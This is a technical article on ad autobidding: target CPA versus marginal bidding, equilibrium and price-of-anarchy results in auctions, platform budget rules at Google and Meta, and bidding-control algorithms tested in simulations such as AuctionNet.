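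An extra dollar brought fewer applicants in richer countries and for more senior jobs, where employers bid more. LinkedIn withheld the actual values, so the results don't show the ratio of average to marginal cost. The company also tested whether the uneven split harmed performance and found no significant effect. This result reveals little about how fast costs rise, because on the smooth curve with k = 1.6, a 60/40 split would lose only about half a percent of the conversions.

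Most advertising experiments don't vary the budget. Waisman and Gordon (2023), in *Multi-cell experiments for marginal treatment effect estimation of digital ads*, illustrate the problem with a retailer's Facebook test of about 25 million users. Facebook made 70% of them eligible to see the ads, and 37% of the eligible group saw one. The published purchase rates imply that the ads added about three purchases for every 10,000 people who saw them. The retailer can use that average to judge whether the campaign was worth running, but not whether to pay to reach more people, who may respond differently from those the ads reached first.

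Waisman and Gordon propose dividing the audience at random into several cells, each with its own control group and a different budget per person. The total budget doesn't have to grow. The differences between cells show how the effect of an ad changes as a campaign reaches further into its audience. That relationship should stay useful when ad prices change, so the advertiser can combine it with current prices to choose a budget. Waisman and Gordon had no data from such an experiment, so they tested the method on simulations calibrated to the Facebook experiment, where it recovered nearly all the profit lost to bad budget choices. The simulations use response curves that Waisman and Gordon chose, and a model in which a person either sees the ad or doesn't, although Facebook users could see it several times.

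A larger data set seems to suggest that marginal and average returns are close. Google's *The Effectiveness Equation Part II* reports that the consultancy Ekimetrics reviewed 668 statistical studies of marketing spending in five European countries and found that results grow almost in proportion to spending until returns begin to diminish. In that range k would be close to 1. But the finding comes from comparing brands that spend more with brands that spend less, so it has the problem that LinkedIn's experiment was designed to avoid. It also covers all media together, and Google sells advertising.

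V is uncertain too, because a platform credits itself with some sales that would have happened anyway. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes an experiment in which eBay stopped its Google search ads in some cities and kept them in others. The return on that spending was −63%, so eBay recovered 37 cents of each dollar. If the ads caused only half of the reported conversions, each reported conversion is worth V/2 on average and the target should be V/(2k), or $5 instead of $10 in the example. An experiment can measure that share, and Google has lowered the minimum spend for one from as much as $100,000 to $5,000. The measured return also depends on which products' sales are credited to an ad. Across nearly 600 campaigns at the grocery chain Albertsons, that choice shifted measured ROAS by 35% on average, according to Kellogg Insight.

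### Why a profit-seeking advertiser might still choose an average

In a truthful auction, an advertiser who wants profit can simply bid V for every conversion, without estimating k. Choosing a target that gives no direct control over marginal cost therefore looks irrational. One reply is that an average is easy to check, since the advertiser only has to divide spending by sales. Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, set out the model behind another, that a target protects the advertiser from a platform that changes its rules after seeing the bids. This holds even for a bidder who knows V exactly. The game has four stages:

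1. The auctioneer announces a second-price auction with a reserve price, the minimum price for a conversion.
2. The bidder chooses a format, either a marginal bid or a target CPA, and submits a number.
3. The auctioneer, having seen the number, may change the reserve price, even separately for each query and each advertiser.
4. The software bids, the auctions run and the bidder pays.

If the auctioneer can commit to its rules, there is no third stage and the two formats are equivalent. In one format the bidder bids V directly, and in the other it chooses the target that makes the software bid V. On the smooth curve with V = $16, both formats give 100 conversions for $1,000.

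They differ if the auctioneer can raise the reserve price after seeing the bids. Suppose there are no rival bidders and publishers' minimum prices produce the same cost curve. If the bidder submits a marginal bid of $16, the auctioneer raises the reserve price to $16, and the 100 conversions cost $1,600 and yield no profit. A bidder who expects this bids less, as in a first-price auction. Her best bid is $10, which wins about 46 conversions at $10 each, for a profit of $274.

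If she submits a target of $10 instead, the auctioneer earns $10 per conversion, so it wants to sell as many as possible. A higher reserve price would remove the cheap conversions that offset the expensive ones in the average. With a $10 reserve, the software could buy only the same 46 conversions. The auctioneer therefore does best with no reserve price. The bidder then gets 100 conversions for $1,000 and makes a profit of $600, and the auctioneer also earns more, $1,000 instead of $457. Mehta and Perlroth prove that the bidder always does better with the target in this one-bidder model. The auctioneer's gain requires a further condition on how supply grows with price, and they give a counterexample in which it earns more from marginal bids when conversions are valuable enough.

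Mehta and Perlroth extend the bidder's result to auctions with rivals, provided that the auctioneer can set a reserve price for each query and advertiser. If the bidder submits whatever marginal bid she was considering as a target instead, the auctioneer can still set the reserve price at that number and reproduce the old outcome, so any other choice must earn it at least as much. They show that the bidder's own payments are then at least as high as before. Her cost per conversion is the same in both cases, so she gets at least as many conversions, and sometimes more. If the auctioneer can set only one reserve price for all queries, the proof also requires that all rivals who use targets end up with the same final bid.

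The argument depends on what the bidder believes, not on whether the platform changes its reserve prices. An honest auctioneer can therefore lose revenue if a bidder wrongly expects no reserve price, sets a target below the real one and wins nothing. The game is also played only once. Mehta and Perlroth, who both work at Google, acknowledge that repeated dealings, experiments and outside audits can give advertisers reason to trust the announced rules. They add that the argument may still apply to advertisers who find monitoring too costly or fear changes too small to detect.

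The model also leaves out budgets, which weaken the protection. Suppose the bidder with the $10 target has only $400 to spend. With no reserve price, she gets about 56 conversions at an average of roughly $7. With a reserve price of $10, she gets 40, and the auctioneer still collects $400. The auctioneer therefore loses no revenue by raising the price until her average reaches the target.

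## Equilibrium analysis: many constrained bidders in the same auctions

In the example with fifty conversions, prices stayed fixed while one bidder adjusted its bids. In a real market, other advertisers' bids set the prices, and many of those bids also come from autobidders with targets. When one autobidder raises its multiplier, the rivals that still outbid it pay more for their ads. Their average costs rise, so they lower their own multipliers, which changes the prices the first bidder faces. An equilibrium is a set of multipliers at which no bidder has a reason to change its own.

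### Maximal pacing

Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, wrote a definition that later work has adopted. They measure an ad's value to a bidder in dollars, as the expected number of conversions times the target CPA. A conversion under a $10 target counts as $10 of value. Every target then becomes the same rule, which the literature calls a target of 1: a bidder may not spend more than the value it wins. Each bidder scales all its values by one multiplier α, between 1 and a high upper bound A, to get its bids. (An $18 bid under a $10 target means α = 1.8.) In second-price auctions, the multipliers form an autobidding equilibrium if every ad sells and four conditions hold:

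1. The highest bid wins each ad, and tied bidders may share it.
2. The winner pays the next-highest bid.
3. No bidder spends more than the value it wins.
4. Every bidder whose multiplier is below A spends exactly the value it wins.

Condition 4, maximal pacing, requires a bidder whose return constraint is slack to have its multiplier at the upper bound. This kind of equilibrium therefore excludes satisficers, which might stop raising their multipliers while their constraints are still slack.

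Hansen, Li and Nie (2026), in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, set the upper bound on multipliers at one plus the sum of all values divided by the smallest value. In single-winner auctions, a bidder with a multiplier that high wins every ad it values, because a rival who outbid it would have to pay more than everything on sale is worth. So a bidder in these auctions can have a slack target in equilibrium only if it already wins every ad it values.

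For bidders with a budget and no target, the multiplier lies between 0 and 1, and a bidder with money left over must bid its full value. This assumes the advertiser has stated what a click is worth. Volume maximization doesn't cap bids at a stated value, so the budget version of the model describes a less aggressive bidder than Google's Maximize conversions.

Li and Tang give an example in which no ordinary equilibrium exists under any tie-breaking rule. They prove that an equilibrium always exists once bidders can share tied ads. In practice, rival bidders could end up sharing an ad if their multipliers drift slightly up and down around the equilibrium, so that each wins it some of the time.

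Adding up condition 3 over all bidders extends the earlier limit on what a platform can earn from one advertiser to the whole market. Aggarwal and colleagues call this market-wide limit liquid welfare. It is the total value that advertisers receive, measured by their own targets, with each advertiser's value capped at its budget. But none of the four conditions limits a single bid or the price of a single ad.

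### Two bidders and two queries

Deng, Mao and colleagues use a small example in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021) to show the loss this omission can cause. Two bidders with targets of 1 compete for two search queries, which they value as follows.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bidder A | $1 | $0.01 |
| Bidder B | $0 | $1 |

The best allocation gives query 1 to A and query 2 to B, for a total value of $2. But A has no competition for query 1, so it wins $1 of value there for free and can spend that much elsewhere while still meeting its target. With a multiplier above 100, A bids more than $1 for query 2 and wins it at B's bid of $1. A has then spent $1 on $1.01 of value, which is within its target. To win query 2 back, B would have to pay more than $1 for something worth $1 to it, which would violate its target. Total value falls from $2 to $1.01.

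A paid 100 times what query 2 was worth to it. This is the same behavior as buying $16 conversions under a $10 target, except that here A outbids B, which values the query 100 times as much as A does. B loses because it has no cheap ads elsewhere to bring down its average cost.

Maximal pacing makes this the only possible allocation. Without it, the efficient allocation could also be stable, because B could bid $3 for query 2 and A, which could not afford to beat that, could leave its multiplier at 1. With maximal pacing, A must raise its multiplier to the bound, which is 202 with these values, because its target is slack. A then bids $2.02 for query 2, and B would miss its target if it won at that price. If A's software stopped after winning query 1, A would lose one cent of value and B would gain a dollar, but the platform would collect one cent from B instead of a dollar from A.

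B also has a reason to loosen its target. Suppose query 2 comes up often enough for the two bidders to share it. If B lets its autobidder pay up to $1.50 per dollar of value, it wins about a third of query 2 under the four conditions. To win half, it would have to allow about $2. The rival can afford the rest because it wins its other query for free, so B can recover only part of what it lost, and only by exceeding its original limit.

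### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible allocation. Some papers define it as the optimum divided by the worst equilibrium and others use the inverse, so 2 and 1/2 mean the same thing. In the example the ratio is $2 / $1.01, and it approaches 2 as A's value for query 2 shrinks toward zero. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that the price of anarchy is at most 2 in any truthful auction with one winner per query, however many autobidders compete.

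The proof for bidders with only targets has three steps. An ad is misplaced if it goes to anyone other than the bidder who values it most.

- The winner of a misplaced ad pays at least the bid of the bidder who values it most. That bidder's multiplier is at least 1, so the price is at least the ad's highest value. Revenue is therefore at least the best possible value of all misplaced ads.
- No bidder pays more than the value it wins, so total value is at least as large as revenue, and so at least the best possible value of the misplaced ads.
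- Total value is also at least the value of the ads that went to the right bidder.

Adding the last two statements shows that the total value is at least half the optimum. The cost target applies to A's average cost, which lets A waste query 2. The target also limits this waste, because a bidder can overpay only as much as the value it has won allows.

Deng and colleagues reduce the loss by changing the auction. Before ranking the bidders, the platform adds a boost of c times the bidder's value for the ad to each bid, and it subtracts the winner's boost from the price. With c = 1, A would have to pay $1.99 for query 2, more than the $1.01 of value it could win in total. In general, the worst-case total value rises to (c + 1)/(c + 2) of the optimum, which is 1/2 with no boost, 2/3 with c = 1 and 9/10 with c = 8. The 2/3 bound is tight, because if A valued query 1 at $2 instead of $1, it could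 afford query 2 at $1.99, and total value would be $2.01 out of a possible $3.

Boosts come out of the platform's revenue, which falls toward zero as c grows. In experiments, Deng and colleagues found that a well-chosen c raised both revenue and total value, while too large a c could lower revenue. For bidders who also have budgets, the platform must base the boosts on a planned allocation, and the guarantee is relative to how good that plan is.

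Other auction designs help less than boosts. Mehta (2022), in *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting*, designed a randomized auction with a price of anarchy of about 1.896 for two bidders. Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022), in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, lowered this to 1.8 with a non-truthful randomized auction. They also proved that no auction can guarantee a price of anarchy below 2 as the number of advertisers grows. Boosts can do better because the platform uses its own information about values as well as the bids.

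Advertisers with targets also compete with advertisers who want profit. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) puts the worst case for first-price auctions at 1/2 of the highest possible total value with autobidders alone, and at about 0.457 with both kinds of bidder. With profit-seekers alone and independent values, the figure is 1 − 1/e², or about 0.865. A typical market may lose far less than these worst cases.

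### Better bidders, worse markets

The 1/2 for first-price auctions assumes that a bidder can choose a different multiplier for every auction. If each bidder must use one multiplier everywhere, a first-price market reaches the full optimum. In the example, A could not win query 2 with a single multiplier, because bidding $1.01 for an ad worth one cent would mean bidding, and paying, $101 for query 1. With separate multipliers, A could bid almost nothing for query 1 and just over $1 for query 2.

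*Autobidder's Dilemma* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies the cases between using one multiplier for all auctions and using a separate one for each. It divides the market into slices, such as separate ad exchanges, and lets each bidder choose one multiplier per slice. Dividing a slice further never improves the guarantee and may worsen it. With two or more slices, the guarantee is at most 4/5 of the optimum, and it falls to 1/2 when every auction is its own slice.

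The guarantee also depends on how balanced the slices are, which the paper measures by the smallest bidder's share of the value in each slice. A bidder that holds most of the value in a slice faces little competition there, so it wins at low prices and has slack to spend elsewhere. In a balanced slice, every bidder has value at stake, so competition keeps prices close to values.

Deng and colleagues compare the result to the prisoner's dilemma. A bidder with finer control never does worse if the others' bids stay fixed, so every advertiser has a reason to want it, but the market as a whole can lose when everyone has it. An earlier empirical study by some of the same researchers found the same pattern. The theorem assumes that autobidders never bid below value in a slice until they have won all the ads there that they value most, and real bidders may not follow this rule. The result also applies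 only to first-price auctions, since a second-price market can lose half its value even when every bidder has a single multiplier.

### Many equilibria, and none easy to find

A market can have more than one equilibrium. In an example from Li and Tang, one bidder values two ads at $2 and $1, and another values them at $1 and $2. If both have a multiplier of 2, each wins its favorite ad for $2. If one has a multiplier of 2 or more and the other has a multiplier of 1, the bidder with the higher multiplier wins both ads, paying $3 for $3 of value, and the other wins nothing. Both bidders meet their targets in both cases. In simulated markets, Li and Tang found that an advertiser quite often wins nothing in one equilibrium and a substantial amount in another. These differences seemed to shrink as more bidders entered, but in large, realistic markets, small changes in predicted values led to large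 changes in results.

They also proved that even an approximate equilibrium is hard to compute in general. In their proof, each bidder behaves like a logic gate in a circuit. The bidder wins up to three ads whose prices depend on other bidders' multipliers. If those prices are high, its target keeps its multiplier low. If they are low, it has room to spend more and its multiplier rises, which raises prices for bidders at other gates. Finding multipliers that satisfy everyone is as hard as finding a stable state of the circuit. The problem belongs to PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no known method finds one quickly in every case.

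According to *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026), every equilibrium reaches at least half of the optimal welfare, but deciding whether a market has an equilibrium that does even slightly better than half is NP-hard. Also in 2026, Hansen, Li and Nie studied shopping ads, where one retailer may promote several products in the same auction. They relax maximal pacing so that it applies only to bidders who leave more than a share γ of their allowance unspent. Finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-hard for every γ below 1, even within a single auction. At γ = 0.9, for example, a bidder may leave 90% of its allowance unspent without having to bid higher.

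Prices in these auctions also depend on ads that people don't see. *GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one advertiser's two products take both positions with bids of $10 and $8, and pay $7 a click because of a third product that isn't shown. If the owner of that hidden product cuts its bid to $5, the winner's price falls to $6, the bid of another hidden product.

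Huang and colleagues also found an exception to the hardness results. Their algorithms compute exact equilibria in polynomial time when either the number of advertisers or the number of positions is fixed. Their bound on the running time is the number of products raised to roughly the cube of the number of advertisers. With ten advertisers the exponent is about 1,000, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

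Platforms' software adjusts multipliers as results come in, rather than solving for an equilibrium before the auctions run. The hardness results still matter, because if such adjustments always settled quickly, simulating them would be a quick way to find an equilibrium. So unless all PPAD problems can be solved quickly, there must be markets in which constrained bidders keep adjusting to one another for a very long time. The proofs use specially constructed markets, so they do not show how common such markets are.

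The same links between bidders interfere with experiments. When a platform tests a new rule on half its users or advertisers, the bidders in the test change the prices that everyone else pays, so the test affects the other half too. In simulated second-price markets, Li and Tang found hard-to-predict biases in both kinds of test, which they warn can lead a platform to the wrong decision.

### When misreporting a target pays

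Second-price auctions are truthful for a single ad, but an advertiser who uses an autobidder submits a target instead of a bid, and the target affects many auctions at once. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that truthfulness can fail even if every individual auction is truthful.

In their example, each ad leads to one conversion and the software bids the target. Advertiser a, with a true target of $4, competes for one ad against rivals with targets of $5, $2 and $1, and for another ad against only the $1 rival. If it reports $4, it wins the second ad for $1. If it reports more than $5, it wins both for $6, an average of $3 per conversion, still under its true target. The advertiser gains by overstating its target because the software, when given the true one, leaves some of the allowed spending unused. Software that maximized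 volume under the $4 target would have bought both ads without the false report.

Their general theorem shows that, for advertisers who want revenue, a system gives no reason to misreport only if the average cost it delivers equals the reported target and the revenue it delivers never falls when the target rises. The cost must equal the target because, if a campaign with a $10 target delivered conversions at $7, an advertiser whose true limit was $8 could report $10 and still be within its limit. A platform that wants honest targets therefore has a reason beyond extra revenue to spend up to the target. But the model has no budgets, so the theorem does not settle how a platform should treat a campaign whose budget runs out first. For advertisers who want profit, only trivial systems remove the reason to misreport if the platform does not know what a conversion is worth to them.

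An advertiser can also gain by misreporting in the opposite direction. Li and Tang construct a market in which an advertiser lowers its target CPA and ends up with more value. The lower target forces its multiplier down, and two rivals with linked prices reduce theirs in step. A fourth bidder now pays less and uses the slack to raise its own multiplier, which makes some ads more expensive for the two rivals. To stay within its target, one of them gives up part of an ad it shares with the first advertiser, who wins that part despite its stricter limit. An advertiser could hardly plan for this, since it would need to know everyone else's values and targets.

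With several equilibria, it is unclear what it means for an auction to be truthful. Alimohammadi and colleagues proposed a strict test, under which an advertiser's worst outcome from a true report must be at least as good as its best outcome from any false one. First-price and second-price auctions both fail it. The test is hard to pass when one report can lead to very different results, as in the market where an aggressive bidder wins both ads and its rival gets nothing.

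*Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* replaces the test with two weaker ones. A risk-averse advertiser judges each target it could report by the worst equilibrium that could result, and an optimistic advertiser by the best. In the market with two ads, the risk-averse advertiser would consider the equilibrium where it wins nothing, and the optimistic advertiser the one where it wins $3 of value. Under either test, an advertiser in a second-price auction gains nothing by reporting a target below its true one.

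This does not contradict Li and Tang, whose advertiser moves from one particular equilibrium to another, so its result can improve even if its worst and best cases do not. The proof for risk-averse advertisers also relies on equilibria in which winners bid infinitely high to keep others out. These bids do not raise what the winners pay, because they pay the second price. Such equilibria satisfy the definition, but a cautious advertiser might reasonably ignore them. The tests cover only targets below the true one, on the ground that a higher one could break the advertiser's real limit, but in the Baidu example the advertiser gained by reporting a higher target.

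Li and Tang argue that first-price auctions avoid most of these problems if the platform holds each bidder to a single multiplier. Each ad then goes to the bidder with the highest target-adjusted value, who pays that amount. The outcome is unique, a bidder never wins less by loosening its target, and reporting the true target is the best strategy. Every conversion costs the target, so average and marginal cost are equal and bidders have no slack to outbid others.

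The drawback is that the bidder no longer gets any conversions for less than its target. On the earlier price list, if rivals' bids stayed the same, a bidder paying its $10 target for every conversion would win 20 conversions for $200 instead of 40 for $400. Li and Tang consider the outcome fair even though it is not the best for each bidder in hindsight. In November 2021, Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games to first-price rules but left Search and Shopping as they were.

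### Known values, stable markets and a neutral platform

The models take each bidder's values as given, but in practice these values are a platform's predictions and can be wrong. The guarantee of half the optimum also assumes that one bidder's value for an ad contains no information about another's. If a rival's prediction reveals something about the ad that a bidder's own prediction missed, the loss in a second-price auction has no upper limit.

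Equilibrium analysis also assumes a fixed collection of auctions in which all bidders have finished adjusting. The bound from Deng and colleagues' 2021 paper holds even while bidders are still adjusting, as long as their multipliers are at least 1 and keep every bidder within its target. But staying within the target is difficult in a market that changes from hour to hour.

The third assumption is that the platform is neutral: it runs the announced auction, and its autobidders pursue only the advertisers' goals. This assumption does not hold for pricing in the model where a single auctioneer raises reserve prices after seeing the bids. Where several equilibria exist, a platform that controls all the multipliers could choose among them without breaking any rule or missing any target. Li and Tang point out that a seller may prefer a lopsided equilibrium, even though it brings in $3 instead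 of $4 in their two-ad market, because the aggressive bidder's high multiplier can also raise prices in other auctions that the bidder never wins.

Liquid welfare values each conversion at the advertiser's reported target. If no budget binds and every advertiser raises its target CPA by 20%, liquid welfare rises by 20% even if the allocation of ads stays the same. The efficiency results therefore cannot establish whether advertisers are better off with looser targets.

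## Algorithm tests and platform rules: how budgets and cost targets are enforced and missed

Equilibrium analysis assumes that every bidder stays within its limits. In practice, a budget is easier to enforce than a cost target, because the platform can count its own charges but has to predict sales, which arrive late and are often few. *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that bidding software always stays within the budget, because the platform steps in when money is short. It treats the cost target as a soft constraint, because the true cost per conversion is known only after bidding ends.

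### What Google and Meta promise

On Google, an advertiser sets an average daily budget. For most campaigns, she never pays more than twice that amount in a day or 30.4 times that amount in a month (30.4 is the average number of days in a month). A $10 budget therefore allows charges of up to $20 in a day and $304 in a month. According to Google's *About spending limits*, Google covers the excess when the software stops too late to keep within these limits. If a day's clicks cost $23, Google bills $20, and if a month's clicks cost $310, it bills $304.

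Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* says that advertisers cannot opt out of the daily margin. Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget* says that a campaign stops running when it reaches its monthly limit, but the monthly total can still surprise an advertiser. A campaign that runs on only 16 days a month still aims to spend the full $304, or $19 a day. Changing the budget partway through the month can also affect the total. In Google's example, an advertiser raises her daily budget from $10 to $20 on 16 September. Her spending is capped at the whole month's $300 for the first 15 days and at another $300 for the remaining 15, so she could pay up to $600, although her daily budgets add up to $450.

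Meta allows a smaller margin over a shorter period. Jon Loomer's *Increased Budget Flexibility*, a practitioner's note, quotes a Meta message telling advertisers that it may exceed a daily budget by up to 75% on a good day but will not spend more than seven times the daily budget in a week. The earlier margin was 25%, so the daily limit on a $20 budget rose from $25 to $35. Meta also lets ad sets, the groups of ads that can each have their own budget, share up to 20% of their money with one another. By the figures in Meta's developer guide, an ad set with $10 a day can then spend up to $21 in a day and $84 in a week, $14 more than its own weekly budget.

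Both companies promise only to try to meet cost targets. Google does not offer to cover the difference when a campaign misses its target CPA. It also describes the target inconsistently. Its page on Target CPA treats the figure as an aim, but Google's *Troubleshoot performance fluctuations and changes in Search campaigns* says that the strategy seeks conversions "at or below" it.

The one exception is Google display campaigns in which the advertiser chooses to pay for each conversion instead of each click. Google then carries the risk that clicks do not lead to sales. These campaigns have no daily spending limit, only the monthly one, presumably because the charges arrive as late and as irregularly as the conversions do.

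### Thirty sales a month

Google tells advertisers that it is normal for results to vary and lists ten common reasons. The list omits chance, which may matter more than any of those reasons in a small campaign.

Suppose a shop spends $300 a month with a target of $10, and the software's predictions are perfect, so that the clicks it buys should bring 30 sales on average. If people decide independently whether to buy, the number of sales follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent, individually unlikely events. The probability of exactly n sales is

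e^(−30) × 30^n / n!

The realized CPA is $300/n, which is between $9 and $11 only if n is between 28 and 33. This happens in 41% of months. Chance alone puts the CPA above $11 in 33% of months and below $9 in the other 26%. In about one month in six, it is above $12.

The typical deviation, as a share of the expected count, is 1 divided by the square root of that count, or 18% for 30 sales. The next table shows the same calculation for larger campaigns with the same $10 target.

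| Expected sales a month | Months with a CPA above $11 | Months with a CPA below $9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 33% | 26% |
| 100 | 17% | 13% |
| 300 | 5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | under 1% | under 1% |

Google's advice to judge a campaign over at least 30 conversions is therefore a low standard. The noise also makes it hard to notice when a limit has loosened. If the average cost per sale rose from $10 to $11, the shop would need about 400 sales to detect the change, because the typical deviation at that point is 5%, half the size of the increase. At 30 sales a month, that would take over a year.

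The calculation assumes that the software spends the $300 regardless of results. Real autobidders react to results, which can narrow the spread, but they cannot reliably distinguish bad luck from a bad prediction.

### One pass through the control loop

The software that Yang and colleagues built at Naver, a South Korean internet company, recalculates the budget multiplier and the target multiplier at every interval to apply the rule of the smaller multiplier. Suppose that halfway through the month the shop has spent $140 and made 12 sales.

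1. **Count.** The remaining budget is $300 − $140 = $160. The allowance under the target is $10 × 12 − $140 = −$20, so the campaign is $20 over.
2. **Forecast.** From the campaign's history, a model predicts how many auctions remain and how total cost and total sales will respond to the multiplier. Say that a multiplier of $11 per expected sale would bring 12 more sales for $100, and one of $15 would bring 17 more for $160.
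3. **Solve.** The budget allows a multiplier of $15, which would use up the $160. The target allows only $11. At that level the 12 new sales earn an allowance of $120 and cost $100, which makes up the missing $20. The software takes the smaller figure.
4. **Bid.** It bids at $11 for one interval, records the cost and any sales, and starts again.

If the forecasts hold, the month ends with 24 sales for $240, exactly on target, and $60 unspent.

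Now suppose that three more people have already clicked but will not buy until next week. If the software could count those sales now, it would have 15 sales and an allowance of +$10. It could then bid $15, spend the whole budget and finish with 32 sales at about $9.38 each. Whether it spends the last $60 therefore depends on a delay of a few days. Software can correct for typical delays, but the correction is another prediction. Sales can also be low by chance. A campaign that should have had 14 sales by now will have 12 or fewer more than a third of the time, so the software may cut its bids because of random variation.

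Yang and colleagues derive a bound on how far such a loop can overshoot. An error in the estimated number of remaining auctions causes little overshoot, because each new interval starts from the money actually left. But an error in estimating how cost and sales respond to the multiplier, such as overestimating the conversion rate, can recur at every interval, and the possible overshoot then grows in proportion to the number of auctions. The bound covers only expected cost and expected sales, so chance variation like that in the Poisson example can push the actual overshoot higher.

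### Updating the multiplier without a forecast

An older approach, the primal-dual method, uses no forecasts. It keeps a running total of how far the bidder is under or over its target and sets bids based on that total. Feng and colleagues proved guarantees for one such algorithm. They measure value in dollars, as the equilibrium models do, and scale values and costs so that neither exceeds 1 in any auction.

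Let μ be the multiplier on the target, starting at 1. In each auction, the software bids v + v/μ, the formula for a bidder held back only by its target. It then calculates the gain g, the value it won minus the price it paid, and updates

μ ← μ × e^(−g/√T)

where T is the number of auctions in the campaign. Overspending makes g negative, which raises μ and lowers the next bid.

With 10,000 auctions, √T is 100. The software begins by bidding twice an ad's value. If it wins an ad worth 0.4 for 0.6, it has overspent by 0.2 and next bids 1.998 times the value, so a single auction hardly changes the bid. Once total overspending reaches 100, the software bids only 1.37 times the value, and at 500 it bids barely more than the value itself. If the campaign is 100 under its allowance, the software bids 3.7 times the value. The penalty grows exponentially with overspending, which is fast enough to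 stop it. Feng and colleagues show that a gentler, quadratic penalty does not give strong enough guarantees.

Regret is the average shortfall in value compared with a bidder that knew every auction in advance. It grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of auctions, so a campaign with 100 times as many auctions loses at most about ten times as much, a far smaller share of the total. Spending can exceed the allowance by at most 2√T × log T. For 10,000 auctions, that is about 1,840, or 18% of the most that the auctions could be worth. For a million auctions, it is under 3%. This is a worst case, and typical ads are worth much less than the maximum, so the bound is a larger share of actual spending than these percentages suggest.

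A strict version never exceeds the cost target. It first bids cautiously to build up a reserve of unused allowance, then runs the main algorithm and uses the reserve to cover any overshoot. Its regret is slightly larger, of order √T × log T. Meeting the budget requires no such reserve. Feng and colleagues describe an intermediate version that meets the budget strictly and the cost target only approximately, without increasing the order of the regret.

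The guarantees hold if the auctions are truthful and arrive as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which real traffic does not do. They also use the predicted value v in place of the value received, so even the strict version keeps the average cost within the target only when it is calculated from predicted sales. The shop with perfect predictions would still have a CPA over $11 in one month out of three.

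### Model-predictive control

The Naver loop uses model-predictive control (MPC), which plans for the rest of the campaign, carries out only the first step, then plans again. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler MPC method from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, for brand ads, whose goal is showings or video views instead of sales.

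The software sets a new multiplier every few seconds or minutes. It first sets a spending goal for the next interval. If 1% of the remaining auctions should fall in that interval, the goal is 1% of the remaining budget. It then uses the bids and spending from the most recent intervals to estimate how spending depends on the bid. A higher bid should never lead to lower spending, so where the data show a drop, the software averages the neighboring points. If bids of $8, $9 and $10 led to spending of $5, $7 and $6, it treats spending as $6.50 at both $9 and $10. Finally, it chooses the bid whose estimated spending matches the goal.

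To enforce a cost cap, the software also calculates a new cap for the rest of the campaign by dividing the remaining budget by the number of conversions still needed. The shop needs 30 sales to average $10 each on a $300 budget. It still needs 18 and has $160 left, so the new cap is $160 / 18 = $8.89. The software picks the highest bid that meets both this cap and the spending goal. The formula assumes that the whole budget will be spent. If sales at $8.89 run out after another $100, the shop will have spent $240 on about 23 sales by the end of the month, or $10.32 each, even though the software stayed within its adjusted cap throughout.

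Chen and colleagues compared the method with two common ones in 100 simulated runs of a video campaign that had a budget but no cost cap. They drew prices and viewing rates from distributions they had fitted to TikTok's auction data. The first common method was a PID controller, which corrects the bid using the current gap between actual and planned spending, the accumulated gap, and how fast the gap is changing. The second adjusted a budget multiplier by a small step after each interval.

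| Method | Share of budget spent | Showings won | Cost per video view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PID controller | 99.9% | 23,759 | $0.01360 |
| Stepwise multiplier | 99.9% | 22,754 | $0.01422 |
| Model-predictive control | 99.8% | 24,582 | $0.01319 |
| Best constant bid, found afterwards | 99.9% | 24,584 | $0.01318 |

All the methods spent almost exactly the full budget, but they paid different amounts per view, with the stepwise method paying 8% more than the best constant bid. The simulation had no cost caps, so it shows little about them. Chen and colleagues also ran a seven-day test on tens of thousands of TikTok brand campaigns, some with cost caps. They report significant improvements in cost and budget use but don't publish the figures.

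The paper does not recommend the method in its current form for ads that aim at sales. A 30-day month has 8,640 five-minute intervals, so a campaign with 30 sales has none in nearly all of them, and the software cannot draw a curve of sales against bids. A brand campaign may count every impression as a result, which gives the software more data.

### Bidders trained on past campaigns

Software can also learn a bidding policy through reinforcement learning (training by reward). Learning by trial and error in live auctions is risky because an exploring bidder can use up a day's budget within minutes, according to *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Most such bidders therefore learn offline from records of past auctions.

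Gao and colleagues built a Decision Transformer, which uses the same type of neural network as a language model. Its input is a sequence of numbers instead of words. For each step of the campaign, the sequence includes the state (time left, unused budget, recent results), the multiplier, and the return-to-go, which is the reward still to come by the end. During training, the model learns which multipliers went with which later rewards. Once trained, it takes a target reward and outputs the next multiplier.

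A model that only copies old campaigns cannot do much better than they did. During training, Gao and colleagues' model proposes variations on the logged multipliers, estimates what each would have earned, and favors those that look better. A second estimate, of the achievable reward, keeps the proposals close to what the data support. The model accounts for the cost target through the reward, which shrinks when the campaign exceeds the target. No step checks whether a multiplier will meet the target, which Yang and colleagues consider a weakness of the whole approach.

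### AuctionNet and the 2024 competition

Researchers compare these bidders mainly on AuctionNet, a simulated ad market released by Alibaba. In each period, 48 advertisers compete for at least 500,000 ad opportunities over 48 steps. A 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, was based on AuctionNet and included a track for generative models such as the Decision Transformer. Gao and colleagues won that track using the core of their method.

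The score combines value and cost:

score = total value won × min{(C / CPA)², 1}

Here C is the target and CPA is the bidder's actual cost per conversion. A bidder at or under the target keeps all of its value. A bidder that exceeds the target by 10% keeps 83%, and one that exceeds it by 20% keeps 69%.

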